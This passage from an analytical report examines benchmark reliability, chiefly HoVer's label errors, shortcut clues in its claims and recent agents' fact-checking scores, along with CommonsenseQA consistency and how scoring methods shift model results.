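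*CommonsenseQA 2.0* tested models on small variations of 60 questions. It grouped "A bird has 3 wings" with "A bird has wings" and "A bird has only one wing", for example, and counted how often a model answered every question in a group correctly. UNICORN answered 68.8% of the individual questions correctly but only 18.3% of the groups. T5 had the same accuracy on individual questions and got 11.7% of the groups.

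The groups had 5.6 questions on average, so a model that got each question right 68.8% of the time, independently of the others, would get every question right in about 12% of the groups. T5 did no better than this, and UNICORN did only slightly better. Their answers to related questions, such as those about birds with three wings, one wing and some wings, were barely more consistent than answers to unrelated questions would have been. CommonsenseQA can't be used to detect this inconsistency because it measures only accuracy on single questions.

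Questions that a model gets wrong don't always test common sense. In a sample the researchers labeled by hand, about a quarter depended on obscure facts, such as whether a male seahorse can give birth. Google search results raised UNICORN's accuracy on these from 60.8% to 83.3%, so most of its errors on them came from missing information. Other errors are closer to the kind the game was meant to expose. For example, GPT-3 answered "yes" when asked whether all the leaves are brown and the sky is gray, a line from a song.

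The new set has some of the same weaknesses as the original. More than 85% of it was written by 55 people, though that is a larger group than the original's ten. The researchers stopped adapting the questions once they published them, so later models can train on them. The published scores come from models far weaker than those of 2026, so they no longer indicate how hard the questions are. Do and colleagues were still using the set in 2024, but it has not replaced the original, which still appears in papers from 2026.

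## How reliable are HoVer's labels, and how close are current models to them?

HoVer's labels should be more reliable than CommonsenseQA's because its annotators could check each claim against articles, while CommonsenseQA's workers had to judge which answer most people would give. Still, roughly 5% to 12% of HoVer's labels seem to be wrong or disputable. Leading models now match 86% to 89% of the labels when given the articles, so many of their apparent errors may be errors in the dataset.

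### How often the annotators agreed

Jiang and colleagues admitted workers to the labelling job only if they scored 80% on a quiz. If a worker's accuracy on test questions later fell below 82%, others redid all of that worker's labels. Five workers then voted on each claim in the job, and their agreement came to 0.63 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

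Observed agreement is the share of pairs of workers who gave a claim the same label. Chance agreement is the share expected if workers labelled at random but used each label as often as they did. If they used SUPPORTED, REFUTED and NOTENOUGHINFO equally often, chance agreement would be 33%, and a kappa of 0.63 would mean that two workers chose the same label about 75% of the time. Other plausible mixes of labels would change the 75% figure by only a few percentage points.

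The agreement score of 0.63 seems to cover only the claims that Jiang and colleagues kept, so agreement across all the claims was probably lower. They dropped 2,222 claims on which workers' votes split two, two and one among the three labels. At least three workers had therefore chosen REFUTED or NOTENOUGHINFO for each dropped claim, so each would have had a majority for NOT-SUPPORTED once the researchers merged those two labels. Dropping these claims made the labels cleaner but also made the dataset easier than a real collection of doubtful claims.

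As a check, another annotator relabelled 100 claims. The new labels matched the majority vote on 63 of them when all three labels were used, and on 90 when REFUTED and NOTENOUGHINFO were merged into one. So 27 of the 37 mismatches were between those two labels, and the other ten were about whether the articles support the claim.

The 10% of mismatches include mistakes by the person doing the recheck, so they don't show that 10% of the labels are wrong. If the majority vote and the recheck were each wrong 5% of the time, independently, they would match on about 90% of claims. The sample is also small, so the true match rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%.

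Two features of the process could have let errors through. The workers who checked the original two-hop claims compared them only with the HotpotQA questions and answers, so a claim based on a wrong answer could enter HoVer labelled SUPPORTED. Jiang and colleagues highlighted the altered words in each claim to save workers effort, which may have made them less likely to notice mistakes elsewhere in the claim.

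### Contradicted or unproven?

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the trouble with REFUTED and NOTENOUGHINFO using the claim "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director". The evidence is a sentence stating that the English director Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight* in 2010. (It actually came out in 2008.)

An annotator who takes "a 2010 movie" to mean *The Dark Knight* will choose REFUTED, because that film's director is English. If the phrase means any film from 2010, the label should be NOTENOUGHINFO, which Jiang and colleagues prefer, because the evidence doesn't rule out that Bale made another film that year with an American director. Bale did star in *The Fighter*, a 2010 film by the American director David O. Russell, so the claim is true even though the evidence doesn't support it.

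The way HoVer adds hops can cause this kind of confusion, because a description such as "the film Roger Yuan appeared in" can fit several films. Claims with more descriptions can be read in more ways.

Merging the labels settles the Bale example, because both annotators' labels become NOT-SUPPORTED, but it can't settle disputes about what counts as support. In another of the paper's examples, an article describes the actress Emilia Fox as educated at Bryanston School in Blandford, and the claim places her education "at Blandford Forum in Blandford". Jiang and colleagues say it is unclear whether this claim is REFUTED or NOTENOUGHINFO, because she could have attended two schools. But Blandford Forum is the town's full name, so a lenient reader might accept the claim as supported.

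### More than one way to prove a claim

HoVer's gold evidence is less certain than its labels. When people looked for the evidence themselves, they often chose slightly different evidence from what the annotators had marked.

| Hops | Exactly the same articles | Exactly the same sentences | Sentence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 86.5% |
| 3 | 82.4% | 73.5% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 65.8% | 42.1% | 87.3% |
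| All | 77.0% | 56.0% | 88.7% |

F1 gives partial credit for overlap, and it is as high for four-hop claims as for two-hop ones. People usually found most of the annotators' sentences and differed over one or two. Claims with more hops also give more chances to differ. If people matched the annotators' choice within each article 87% of the time, they would match it across all articles for 75% of two-hop claims and about 56% of four-hop claims. That would account for more than half of the fall to 42.1%. The rest may come from claims with several valid sets of evidence, though each row is based on only a few dozen claims.

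A model with a low exact-match score may still have found good evidence, which is a reason to prefer the more lenient HoVer score.

### A second look at 300 claims

The most thorough outside check comes from Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, including 300 claims from HoVer, half with each label. Each example pairs a statement with a document, and a model has to decide whether the document supports the statement. They looked for bad labels in four steps:

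1. A language model read each statement without its document and removed those that seemed too vague or subjective to check. A simpler program removed statements that copied the document almost word for word.
2. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the largest Llama 3.1) labelled the remaining examples. At least one of them disagreed with the original label on 40% of the examples.
3. Three judges, all based on GPT-4o-mini, checked whether the disagreeing model's reasoning was complete, coherent and faithful to the document. Only 344 examples passed all three.
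4. Two of the paper's authors read each of the 344, with the model's reasoning in front of them, and recorded whether it was correct and whether anything was debatable.

The reviewers classified 159 examples as ambiguous (9.1% of the whole collection), 117 as mislabelled (6.7%) and 68 as mistakes by the models. They agreed only 52.4% of the time in the first round, and they rechecked many of the disagreements. The most common source of ambiguity was a document that gave incomplete or indirect information, followed by wording with more than one meaning.

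For HoVer, the reviewers judged 19 of the 300 claims (6.3%) ambiguous. They removed these and corrected any labels they thought wrong, which left 148 supported claims and 133 unsupported ones. These are net counts, so they don't show how many labels changed.

The models' scores suggest that few labels were corrected. GPT-4o's macro-F1 on HoVer was 73.2% before the cleaning and 78.2% after it. If a model got 73.2% of 300 claims right, and the 19 claims the reviewers removed were all ones it had got wrong, its accuracy would rise to 78.2% with no corrections. The match is approximate, since macro-F1 and accuracy differ a little, but many corrections would have raised GPT-4o's score further.

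The 6.3% figure is probably too low for HoVer as a whole. In a separate random sample, Seo and colleagues' first filter removed 38 of 100 HoVer claims as vague, and vague claims are the most likely to have disputable labels. People also reviewed only claims where a model's verdict differed from the label and then convinced three judges. If all four models made the same mistake as the annotators, nobody reviewed the claim. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their overall figure of 16% to the original datasets.

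Other parts of the procedure could raise the figure. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) argues that verifying an answer is a very different task from producing it independently. A reviewer who has just read a fluent argument for the opposite label may find a claim more debatable than someone starting fresh. The instructions also encouraged reviewers to consult ChatGPT, though not to trust it fully.

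### Changed rankings

Cleaning the labels changed the models' ranking across the 14 datasets. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to check facts, fell from second place to fifth.

| Model | Original labels | Cleaned labels | Ambiguous examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% (1st) | 86.0% (1st) | 26.7% |
| MiniCheck | 73.4% (2nd) | 81.2% (5th) | 30.9% |
| o1 | 72.7% (3rd) | 85.4% (2nd) | 9.4% |
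| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8% (4th) | 82.9% (3rd) | 8.7% |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7% (5th) | 81.7% (4th) | 11.1% |

The figures are macro-F1 scores. MiniCheck lost its lead over the three models below it because it had matched the original labels on ambiguous examples far more often than those models had. Seo and colleagues conclude that bad labels can distort comparisons between models.

Seo and colleagues are right that 16% of the examples can decide a close ranking. But the way those examples were selected also puts MiniCheck at a disadvantage. An example could count as ambiguous or mislabelled only if a large general-purpose model had disagreed with its label, and any correction adopted that model's answer. The ranking leaves out the four models used for selection, but it includes o1, which comes from the same company as two of them, and R1-Llama, which is built on a model related to a third. Such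 models probably share many of the selecting models' judgements, so they had more to gain from the cleaning than MiniCheck did.

MiniCheck also scored lower than o1 on HoVer's cleaned claims, 76.8% against 84.6%. To see whether training could close this gap, Seo and colleagues generated 25,200 training examples that require facts from several documents. A language model took a fact from one Wikipedia article, asked a question about it and answered from another article, then repeated the process. They report that adding these examples to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model raised its HoVer score from 75.6% to 81.0%.

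### What wrong labels do to a two-label score

On a test with two labels, a model that misjudges a mislabelled claim gets the point. If a is the model's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong labels, its expected score is

observed = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With 10% of labels wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%. The first term covers claims where the model and the label are both right, and the second covers claims where both are wrong. By the same calculation, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 82%.

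| True accuracy | Score with 5% of labels wrong | Score with 10% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 86% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% |
| 80% | 77% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Wrong labels lower good scores and bring them closer together. If 10% of labels are wrong, each point of real difference between two models appears as 0.8 of a point.

The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the annotators'. But a confusing claim may mislead the model and the annotators in the same way, and a fine-tuned model can learn the annotators' habits. Either would raise the score above the formula's prediction, so a score slightly over 90% would not prove that fewer than 10% of the labels are wrong.

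### Current scores with the articles supplied

Many recent HoVer papers test old models, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do. *ReflectFact*, from August 2026, runs its agents on GPT-4o-mini. *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* uses DeepSeek-Coder, and *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) includes other researchers' GPT-3.5 results for comparison.

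Gains in this line of work are small. *Trification* (2025), which plans its checks as a tree, reports macro-F1 gains over earlier systems of 2.00 points on two-hop claims, 2.35 on three-hop claims and 2.41 on four-hop claims. Even on HoVer's full development split, chance alone can change the score for one of these groups by two or three points.

The best source on recent models is *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, November 2026), which tests whether AI agents can find every document of a certain kind in a large collection. In its HoVer task, each document contains one claim and seven to nine Wikipedia paragraphs, including all the gold articles and some distractors. The agent has to list the claims that the paragraphs don't support.

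In the easier version, each agent received 100 claims, 50 of them unsupported. The published precision (the share of flagged claims that were labelled unsupported) and recall (the share of unsupported claims that the agent flagged) are enough to calculate the counts and the accuracy.

| Agent | Unsupported claims flagged, of 50 | Supported claims flagged, of 50 | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
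| GPT-6.1-Sol | 45 | 8 | 87.4% | 87% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 44 | 8 | 86.3% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 | 4 | 88.7% | 89% |

The three agents score within four points of the 90% that people scored with the gold articles in 2020. With 100 claims, those differences could easily be due to chance, as could the differences between the agents. Some of the claims may also have been in the agents' training data, since the claims come from splits with public labels.

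If 10% of the labels are wrong, scores of 86% to 89% correspond to true accuracies of about 95% to 99%. If only 5% are wrong, they correspond to about 90% to 93%. The true accuracy will remain unclear until someone establishes how many labels are wrong. The scores also don't cover searching all of Wikipedia for evidence, where Baleen's 57.5% from 2021 is still the best official result.

### Finding the unsupported claims in a large collection

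The harder version of the test used random halves of a collection of 7,248 claims, only 4% of which were unsupported. F1 fell to about 33%.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 21.8% | 72.6% | 33.4% | $3.97 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 21.3% | 74.7% | 33.0% | $15.22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19.9% | 87.9% | 32.5% | $18.43 |
| GPT-6-Luna, reading every claim | 15.8% | 72.3% | 26.0% | $0.69 |

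Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop across their ten tasks mainly to the difficulty of searching exhaustively. The agents' methods explain their recall. GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra looked at most of the text for fewer than 2% of the HoVer claims and relied on rules and excerpts for the rest. Opus 5.5 used copies of a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, to read everything, and missed far fewer unsupported claims.

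The rarity of unsupported claims is a simpler explanation for the low precision on HoVer. Half the collection contains about 145 unsupported claims and 3,479 supported ones. In the small sample, GPT-6.1-Sol flagged 16% of the supported claims. At that rate, it would flag about 557 supported claims here, along with about 130 unsupported ones, for a precision of 19% and an F1 of 31%. Its actual F1 was 33.4%, so it could have judged these claims as well as it did in the small sample.

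Many of the claims counted as wrongly flagged may really be unsupported. Zhang and colleagues used another model, GPT-6.2-Sol, to review 100 of them, and it attributed 95 to labeling errors. One example is the claim that two plants, Pachystegia and Passiflora, "are not in the family of Passifloraceae". It is labeled SUPPORTED, although the family is named after Passiflora. The claim appears to be rewritten from a yes/no question about whether both plants belong to the family. It is true if it means that they don't both belong, but a reader could easily take it to mean that neither does.

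Judged by the labels, the agents wrongly flagged 12% of the claims in the collection on average. If 95% of those labels are wrong, about 410 claims in each half of the collection have the wrong label. An agent that judged every claim perfectly would then flag about 555 claims but get credit for only 145, for a precision of 26% and an F1 of about 41%. The agents' 33% is much closer to that than to 100%.

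The 95% figure needs some caution because the reviewer was a model related to two of the agents, and no person checked its verdicts. The reviewer didn't always agree with the agents, since it found no label errors on a task about legal citations. But a strict standard of support may explain part of the result. The MExAS task is to find claims that the articles don't give strong reason to believe, and the disputed labels there are all SUPPORTED because the review covered only claims counted as wrongly flagged. Seo and colleagues instead told their models that strong implication was enough, and their cleaning removed a net 17 claims from the unsupported group but only two from the supported group. Some of the disputed labels may be errors, while whether others are correct probably depends on how much a reader is willing to infer.

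## Can a HoVer claim be judged without combining evidence?

HoVer's claims are supposed to require facts from two to four articles, but BERT labelled 63.7% of the development claims correctly when given none of them. Jiang and colleagues ran this test as a sanity check and concluded that the claims contain only limited clues to their labels. The clues still help considerably, since a model would need to label 27% of the claims reliably and guess the rest at random to get the same score.

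One possible clue to a claim's label is its number of hops, which a model can roughly estimate from the claim's length. In the training data, most two-hop and three-hop claims are SUPPORTED and most four-hop claims are NOT-SUPPORTED. A program that always gave the most common training label for each hop count would get 2,017 of the 4,000 development claims right (521 + 968 + 528), or 50.4%.

| Hops | Guess from hop count | BERT, claim only | BERT, gold evidence |
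|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.3% | 57.5% | 79.8% |
| 3 | 52.8% | 67.7% | 83.5% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 63.6% | 78.6% |
| All | 50.4% | 63.7% | 81.2% |

BERT beat this guess by 11 to 15 points at every hop count, so it must have used something else in the wording, or facts it already knew. BERT may have scored lower on two-hop claims partly because far more of these are SUPPORTED in the training data than in the development set.

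The table also complicates the earlier finding that the number of hops matters little once BERT has the evidence. The evidence added 22 points for two-hop claims but only about 15 for longer ones, where BERT could already do more with the wording. The number of hops mattered more for two models with little HoVer training. *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gave them the gold evidence but only 20 HoVer examples. Between two-hop and four-hop claims, the macro-F1 of OpenAI's Codex fell from 70.6% to 63.5%, and that of Google's FLAN-T5 fell from 73.7% to 58.1%. BERT had trained on 18,171 claims, which gave it practice at reading long claims but also a chance to learn clues in their wording.

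### Clues left by the rewriting

Jiang and colleagues don't report which clues BERT used, but the way they altered the claims suggests some candidates.

The name-swapping program was meant to replace each name with another of the same type. In the *Shanghai Noon* claims, however, it replaced the film *Marmaduke* with a person, Steve Jaggi, and the film *Showtime* with the New York Times, presumably because it classified the first title as a person's name and the second as an organisation's. A model can detect such an error without an article, since a newspaper is out of place in a list of films. When the program got the type right, as when it replaced "American" with "Danish", the new claim reads as naturally as the old one.

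The details that workers added to claims may give a subtler clue to the label. The instructions discouraged workers from checking on Wikipedia whether these details were true. In one example, "the artist Ossian Elgstrom studied with in 1907" became "the muralist" he studied with. Such details often go beyond the evidence, while vaguer versions of true claims stay true, so a model could learn to label precisely worded claims as not supported and vague ones as supported, without using any evidence about their subjects.

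Negation is a less likely explanation, because all the negated claims have two hops and BERT's advantage over the hop-count guess was at least as large on claims with more hops. HoVer's makers were still sensible to limit negation, because it easily becomes a clue to the label. When Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues (2024) turned questions from a medical dataset into claims for *CoverBench*, they found that negation had become linked with the "not supported" label.

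The claims in which BERT replaced a word are probably the hardest to recognize as altered, because BERT picks words that fit the sentence, such as "tracks" for "songs".

### What HoVer inherits from HotpotQA

HoVer's two-hop claims began as HotpotQA questions, many of which can be answered without combining two articles. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a version of BERT that read each paragraph separately, so it could not connect facts from different paragraphs. Each question came with the two paragraphs it was written from and eight distractors. The model scored 67.1 F1, while the best system in the comparison scored 69.8.

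People also did nearly as well when the researchers hid one of the two needed paragraphs, scoring 82.1 on 200 bridge questions, compared with 87.4 when they had all ten paragraphs. The researchers then examined 100 bridge questions to find out why one paragraph was so often enough.

| What the question requires | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27% | the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology |
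| One, because the distractors are weak | 35% | the government post of the woman who played Corliss Archer, when only one actress in the ten paragraphs held such a post |
| One, because some facts are redundant | 26% | the industrialist and "father of modern American shipbuilding" who founded Kaiser Ventures, which had only one founder |
| One, because the question is simple | 8% | the release date of an album by the band Poison |

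The other 4% had wrong or ambiguous answers. These questions came from HotpotQA's development set, which also supplied about 60% of the questions Jiang and colleagues used for HoVer. The table therefore describes many of the questions HoVer was built from. It does not cover comparison questions, and on most of those the single-paragraph model did little better than chance.

*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) found much the same with a model that scored each sentence separately. The model picked a sentence containing the answer 57.2% of the time, compared with 5.4% for random choice. One question asks for the head office of the hotel company that the Oberoi family is part of. The intended steps are from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi, but the sentence about the group's head office shares so many words with the question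 that a model can find it without the first step. Another model chose the right answer from ten options 68% of the time without seeing any text, although the wrong answers were random names and probably easy to reject.

Turning a question into a claim removes some of these weaknesses. Someone answering the Kaiser Ventures question can ignore the part about shipbuilding, but someone checking a claim has to confirm that part too, because any part might be false. The weak distractors also matter less when a system has to search all of Wikipedia, which has many actresses with government posts. Min and colleagues' model scored only 38 in that setting.

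Choosing harder distractors would not easily fix tests that supply a few paragraphs. When Min and colleagues picked distractors that misled their model, its score dropped from 67.1 to 46.8, but retraining it on similar distractors raised the score to 60.1.

HoVer's extra hops make the articles harder to find, but this doesn't mean that a model needs every article to reach the right verdict.

Even a model that has every article may not need to connect them to judge a claim. The three-hop claim about Patrick Carpentier is that the Ford Fusion was introduced for 2006 and that the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season drives one in NASCAR. A model could find a matching sentence for each part and answer SUPPORTED without confirming that the rookie and the driver are the same man.

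HoVer could catch this shortcut only with false claims whose parts are each true of somebody, but not all of the same person. The rules for altering claims make such cases rare. Neither the workers nor the name-swapping program could change the title of a gold article, and the longer claims don't name the article in the middle. Most alterations therefore change a detail that a reader can check in one article and leave the links between articles intact.

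Pan and colleagues point out that HoVer is also limited because the steps needed to check a claim are mostly clear from its wording. By contrast, to check "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop", a reader has to realise that the answer depends on when Aristotle lived and when laptops were invented.

### Rejecting a claim with part of the evidence

A claim is SUPPORTED only if the evidence backs all of it. One contradicted detail makes it NOT-SUPPORTED, so a model can sometimes reject a claim after reading only one of its articles.

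A simplified case shows how far this can go. Suppose that half the claims are true and the others each have one false detail, which is equally likely to be in any of a claim's k articles. A reader who has m of those articles, and accepts every claim unless something contradicts it, will be right about all the true claims and m/k of the false ones:

accuracy = ½ + m / (2k)

The reader scores 75% with two of a four-hop claim's articles and 87.5% with three. Real claims are harder because many NOT-SUPPORTED ones are unproven rather than contradicted, and this reader would accept them. Still, the example helps explain how the 2020 program labelled 73.7% of claims correctly even though it rarely found all the evidence.

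A more demanding test is to remove a needed fact and check whether the model answers "not enough information". *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) applied this test to HoVer claims, using a model that had learned the label from examples with only a placeholder in place of the evidence. The model never gave that label when a fact was missing, and it judged 43% of the claims to be supported.

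Nobody checked by hand that the remaining evidence was insufficient. When Qiu and colleagues had people check 250 similar examples about scientific claims, 10.8% were unsuitable, so faulty examples are unlikely to explain a complete failure on HoVer.

The kind of training seems to be the main cause. On 54 scientific claims that people had checked, the model trained on placeholders again detected none of the gaps, while a model trained on passages that resembled the claim but didn't settle it detected 69%. A high HoVer score with all the gold articles supplied therefore doesn't show that a model would detect a missing article.

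### Facts a model already knows

Some claims require no evidence from a model that remembers enough of Wikipedia. One HoVer claim is about the 1994 British romantic comedy in which Charlotte Coleman played Scarlett. Checking it takes three articles, but a model that knows *Four Weddings and a Funeral* may not need any of them. (The claim also says that the film featured the song "Love". The song is "Love Is All Around", so a strict reader might dispute the SUPPORTED label.)

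In a closed-book test, a model has to judge claims from memory. Pan and colleagues gave one to several language models.

| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, reasoning step by step | 57.2% | 53.7% | 51.8% |
| Codex | 55.6% | 53.4% | 45.6% |
| FLAN-T5 | 48.3% | 52.1% | 51.1% |

These are macro-F1 scores, and most are close to chance. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat-style model, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as the BERT model, and surely stored more facts. Yet without evidence, BERT's accuracy was 14 points higher than InstructGPT's macro-F1 on three-hop claims and 12 points higher on four-hop claims. The real gap may be smaller, because macro-F1 penalises a model that favours one label. But BERT's advantage on these longer claims probably came mostly from clues it learned from HoVer's training data.

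Newer models do a little better from memory. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on HoVer's development claims without giving them evidence.

| Model | SUPPORTED claims judged correctly | NOT-SUPPORTED claims judged correctly | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 54% | 55.5% |
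| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 38% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 76% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 83% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29% | 88% | 58.5% |

Bernardelle and colleagues report overall accuracies from 53% to 64%, but these are hard to compare. For every model except Llama-3.1-70B, the published figures imply that only about 41% of the claims were SUPPORTED, although HoVer's development set is evenly split. If so, a program that rejected every claim would have scored about 59%. The averages in the last column don't depend on the mix of labels, and by that measure all five models are within four points of each other.

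A model can average near 50% and still have some knowledge. Llama-3.1-70B rejected most claims, perhaps because it couldn't confirm every part of them, but it was right 70% of the time when it accepted one.

Gold evidence raised the five open models' reported accuracy on HoVer by only 1 to 10 points, to between 61% and 65%. It added 14 to 20 points on FEVEROUS, a similar dataset that also uses tables. The leading agents that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026 scored 86% to 89% when they had the articles, so the gain on HoVer was probably small because the five models used the evidence poorly, not because the evidence hardly matters.

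Zhang and colleagues always supplied the articles, so it is unclear how much of the leading agents' 86% to 89% scores could have come from memory. The agents are far more capable than any model in the closed-book tests and have probably memorized more of Wikipedia. Memory can also lower a score on HoVer. A model that has memorized Christian Bale's filmography might accept the claim about his 2010 film with an American director, which is true but labeled NOT-SUPPORTED.

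### Several versions of the same claim

Many HoVer claims are not independent of each other because they share a source question. Zhang and colleagues found that the 22,171 claims in the training and development splits come from only 7,624 HotpotQA questions, an average of nearly three per question. Versions of a claim can differ by a single word or name.

Most NOT-SUPPORTED claims seem to come from questions that also produced a SUPPORTED claim. This was true of 272 (94%) of the 290 NOT-SUPPORTED claims that Zhang and colleagues drew at random.

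This matters if related claims are in different splits. A model trained on the original *Shanghai Noon* claim, labelled SUPPORTED, could judge the version with Steve Jaggi in the development set by comparing it with the training claim and detecting the changed name, without using the evidence. Such overlap could account for some of BERT's 63.7%, and for some of its score with evidence too.

It is unclear whether this happens, because Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they assigned related claims to splits, and Zhang and colleagues combined the two splits before counting. It should be easy to check, since Zhang and colleagues matched claims to their source questions. Until someone does, fine-tuned models' scores on the development set warrant some caution. The problem is smaller for models that are only prompted, unless they were already trained on HoVer's training claims.

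The related claims could also make a stricter test, in which a model scores a point only if it accepts the original claim and rejects its altered version. Guessing would then score 25% instead of 50%, and a model that accepted or rejected every claim would score zero.

### How far scores fall without the clues

A model given the evidence might not rely on clues in the claim's wording. One way to find out is to train a model on HoVer and test it on claims with fewer such clues.

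Zhu, Si and colleagues (2023), in *EXPLAIN, EDIT, GENERATE*, trained RoBERTa on HoVer's claims with their gold evidence and tested it on several datasets. Two of these, VitaminC and FM2, are designed to make the claim's wording a poor guide to the label. VitaminC pairs claims with slightly different versions of the evidence, and FM2's claims come from a game in which players try to fool each other. The researchers also trained RoBERTa with about 8,500 extra examples, or counterfactuals, in which a program rewrote claims to reverse their labels.

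| Test set | Trained on HoVer | With counterfactuals added |
|---|---|---|
| HoVer | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| FEVER | 76.7% | 78.1% |
| FEVEROUS | 69.4% | 71.6% |
| VitaminC | 67.1% | 67.7% |
| FM2 | 61.5% | 61.2% |

RoBERTa's accuracy was about 15 points lower on VitaminC than on HoVer, and 21 points lower on FM2. This may have been because RoBERTa relied on clues in the wording, but these datasets also differ from HoVer in style and subject. Accuracy was 13 points lower even on FEVEROUS, which wasn't designed to remove such clues. The good score on FEVER suggests RoBERTa had learned something useful about comparing a claim with evidence, though FEVER has clues of its own.

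The gains on VitaminC and FM2 are too small to establish Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that the counterfactuals make models less dependent on misleading patterns. None of the four programs they tried for writing the new claims raised accuracy by a full point on either dataset. The stable HoVer score doesn't establish it either, because the development claims contain the same clues as the training claims, and RoBERTa could have kept using them.

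Another approach is to remove the claims that models can guess. To build CoverBench, Jacovi and colleagues gave two models only the claims from their source datasets and preferred claims that both models got wrong. They reasoned that a model with no evidence can be right only through luck, a shallow rule or having seen the item in training. This filter and a second one, which looked for claims on which the models disagreed, together lowered scores by 3 to 7 points compared with a random selection. CoverBench doesn't include HoVer, but the same method would work on it. However, it would remove only the clues that the chosen models can use. Other patterns may appear only when a model sees the claim and evidence together, as Feng and colleagues showed with SNLI.

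*Causal Walk* (2024) describes a method for reducing bias in models that check claims against several pieces of evidence. It includes new test sets made to expose such bias, but they are based on PolitiHop, a collection of political claims, rather than HoVer.

The most direct test would keep a HoVer claim the same and change its evidence so that the right label changes. A model that relied only on the claim would give the same answer both times and get one wrong. Zhu and colleagues made such examples by changing names, dates and numbers consistently across a claim's evidence. For example, they changed the Ford Fusion's model year from 2006 to 2008. They trained models on these examples but didn't report how well a model trained on HoVer could tell the two versions apart.

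## How much do the prompt, the evidence, the metric and the sample change a score?

A language model can get very different scores on the same items depending on how the test is run and scored. One version of OLMo-7B scores 85.8% on CommonsenseQA by one common method and 70.4% by another. On HoVer, the 2020 program got 73.7% of the labels right but had a HoVer score of 14.5%. "Accuracy on CommonsenseQA" and "performance on HoVer" can therefore each refer to several measurements.

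### Scoring the letter or the words

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) report the two OLMo-7B figures in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing language models. They tested 15 base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

One method is to give the model the question and its five options, labelled A to E, and take the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. The other is to give it only the question, add the text of each option in turn after the word "Answer:", and calculate the probability the model assigns to that text. For the fox question, the experimenter would compare the probabilities of "hen house", "England" and the other options, which would never appear together in the prompt.

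| Model | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 21.0% | 50.9% |
| OLMo-7B | 20.8% | 70.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 20.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.1% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.9% | 69.9% |
| OLMo-7B-0424 (a later version) | 85.8% | 70.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83.2% | 75.8% |

Eight of the 15 models scored about 20% by letter, which is chance. They scored between 51% and 73% by text, so they had some of the relevant knowledge but had not learned to answer with a letter. Gu and colleagues followed OLMo-7B-0424 through its training and found that it began to answer by letter successfully on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, only after about 400 billion tokens.

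The scoring method also affects whether a newer model appears to have improved. OLMo-7B-0424's letter score is 65 points higher than that of the earlier OLMo-7B, but its text score is slightly lower. Its letter score is also higher than that of Llama 3 70B, a model ten times its size that did better on all nine of the other tests in the study. A likely explanation is that OLMo-7B-0424 was trained on similar multiple-choice questions.

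Text scoring may also have a lower ceiling, because some CommonsenseQA questions are hard to answer without comparing the options, for people and probably for models too. When Palta and colleagues had people rate each option without seeing the others, the gold answer received the highest rating on only about 78% of questions. No model in the table scores above 76% with text scoring.

Text scoring requires another choice, because a model tends to find short, common phrases more probable than long, rare ones. Experimenters can leave the probabilities alone, adjust them for the option's length, or compare them with how probable the option is without the question:

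score = ln(P(option | question) / P(option | "Answer:"))

In an invented example, a model gives "England" a probability of 0.02 after the fox question and 0.01 after "Answer:" alone. It gives "hen house" 0.005 and 0.00001. "England" is more probable after the question, but the question only doubles its probability and multiplies that of "hen house" by 500, so the formula selects "hen house".

Gu and colleagues recommend this formula for CommonsenseQA, where it gave the best result for eight of the 15 models. The choice of adjustment changed scores by about three points on average, but the text score for OLMo-7B-0424 ranged from 59.0% to 71.6%.

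Their standard is to run both the letter and the text method and report the higher score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a later family of OLMo models, follows it. This is reasonable for testing weak and strong models together, but it puts two different measurements in one column. Falcon-7B's 73.4% and Llama 3 8B's 73.9% look almost equal, but the first is a text score and the second a letter score, and Falcon-7B scores at chance with the letter method.

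A model's name can refer to more than one version. Song and Park report 76.9% for Llama 3 8B on five-option questions, three points above the letter score in the table. They used the instruction-tuned version, gave it no worked examples, and tested it on a sample of 1,000 questions.

### Option order, examples and wording

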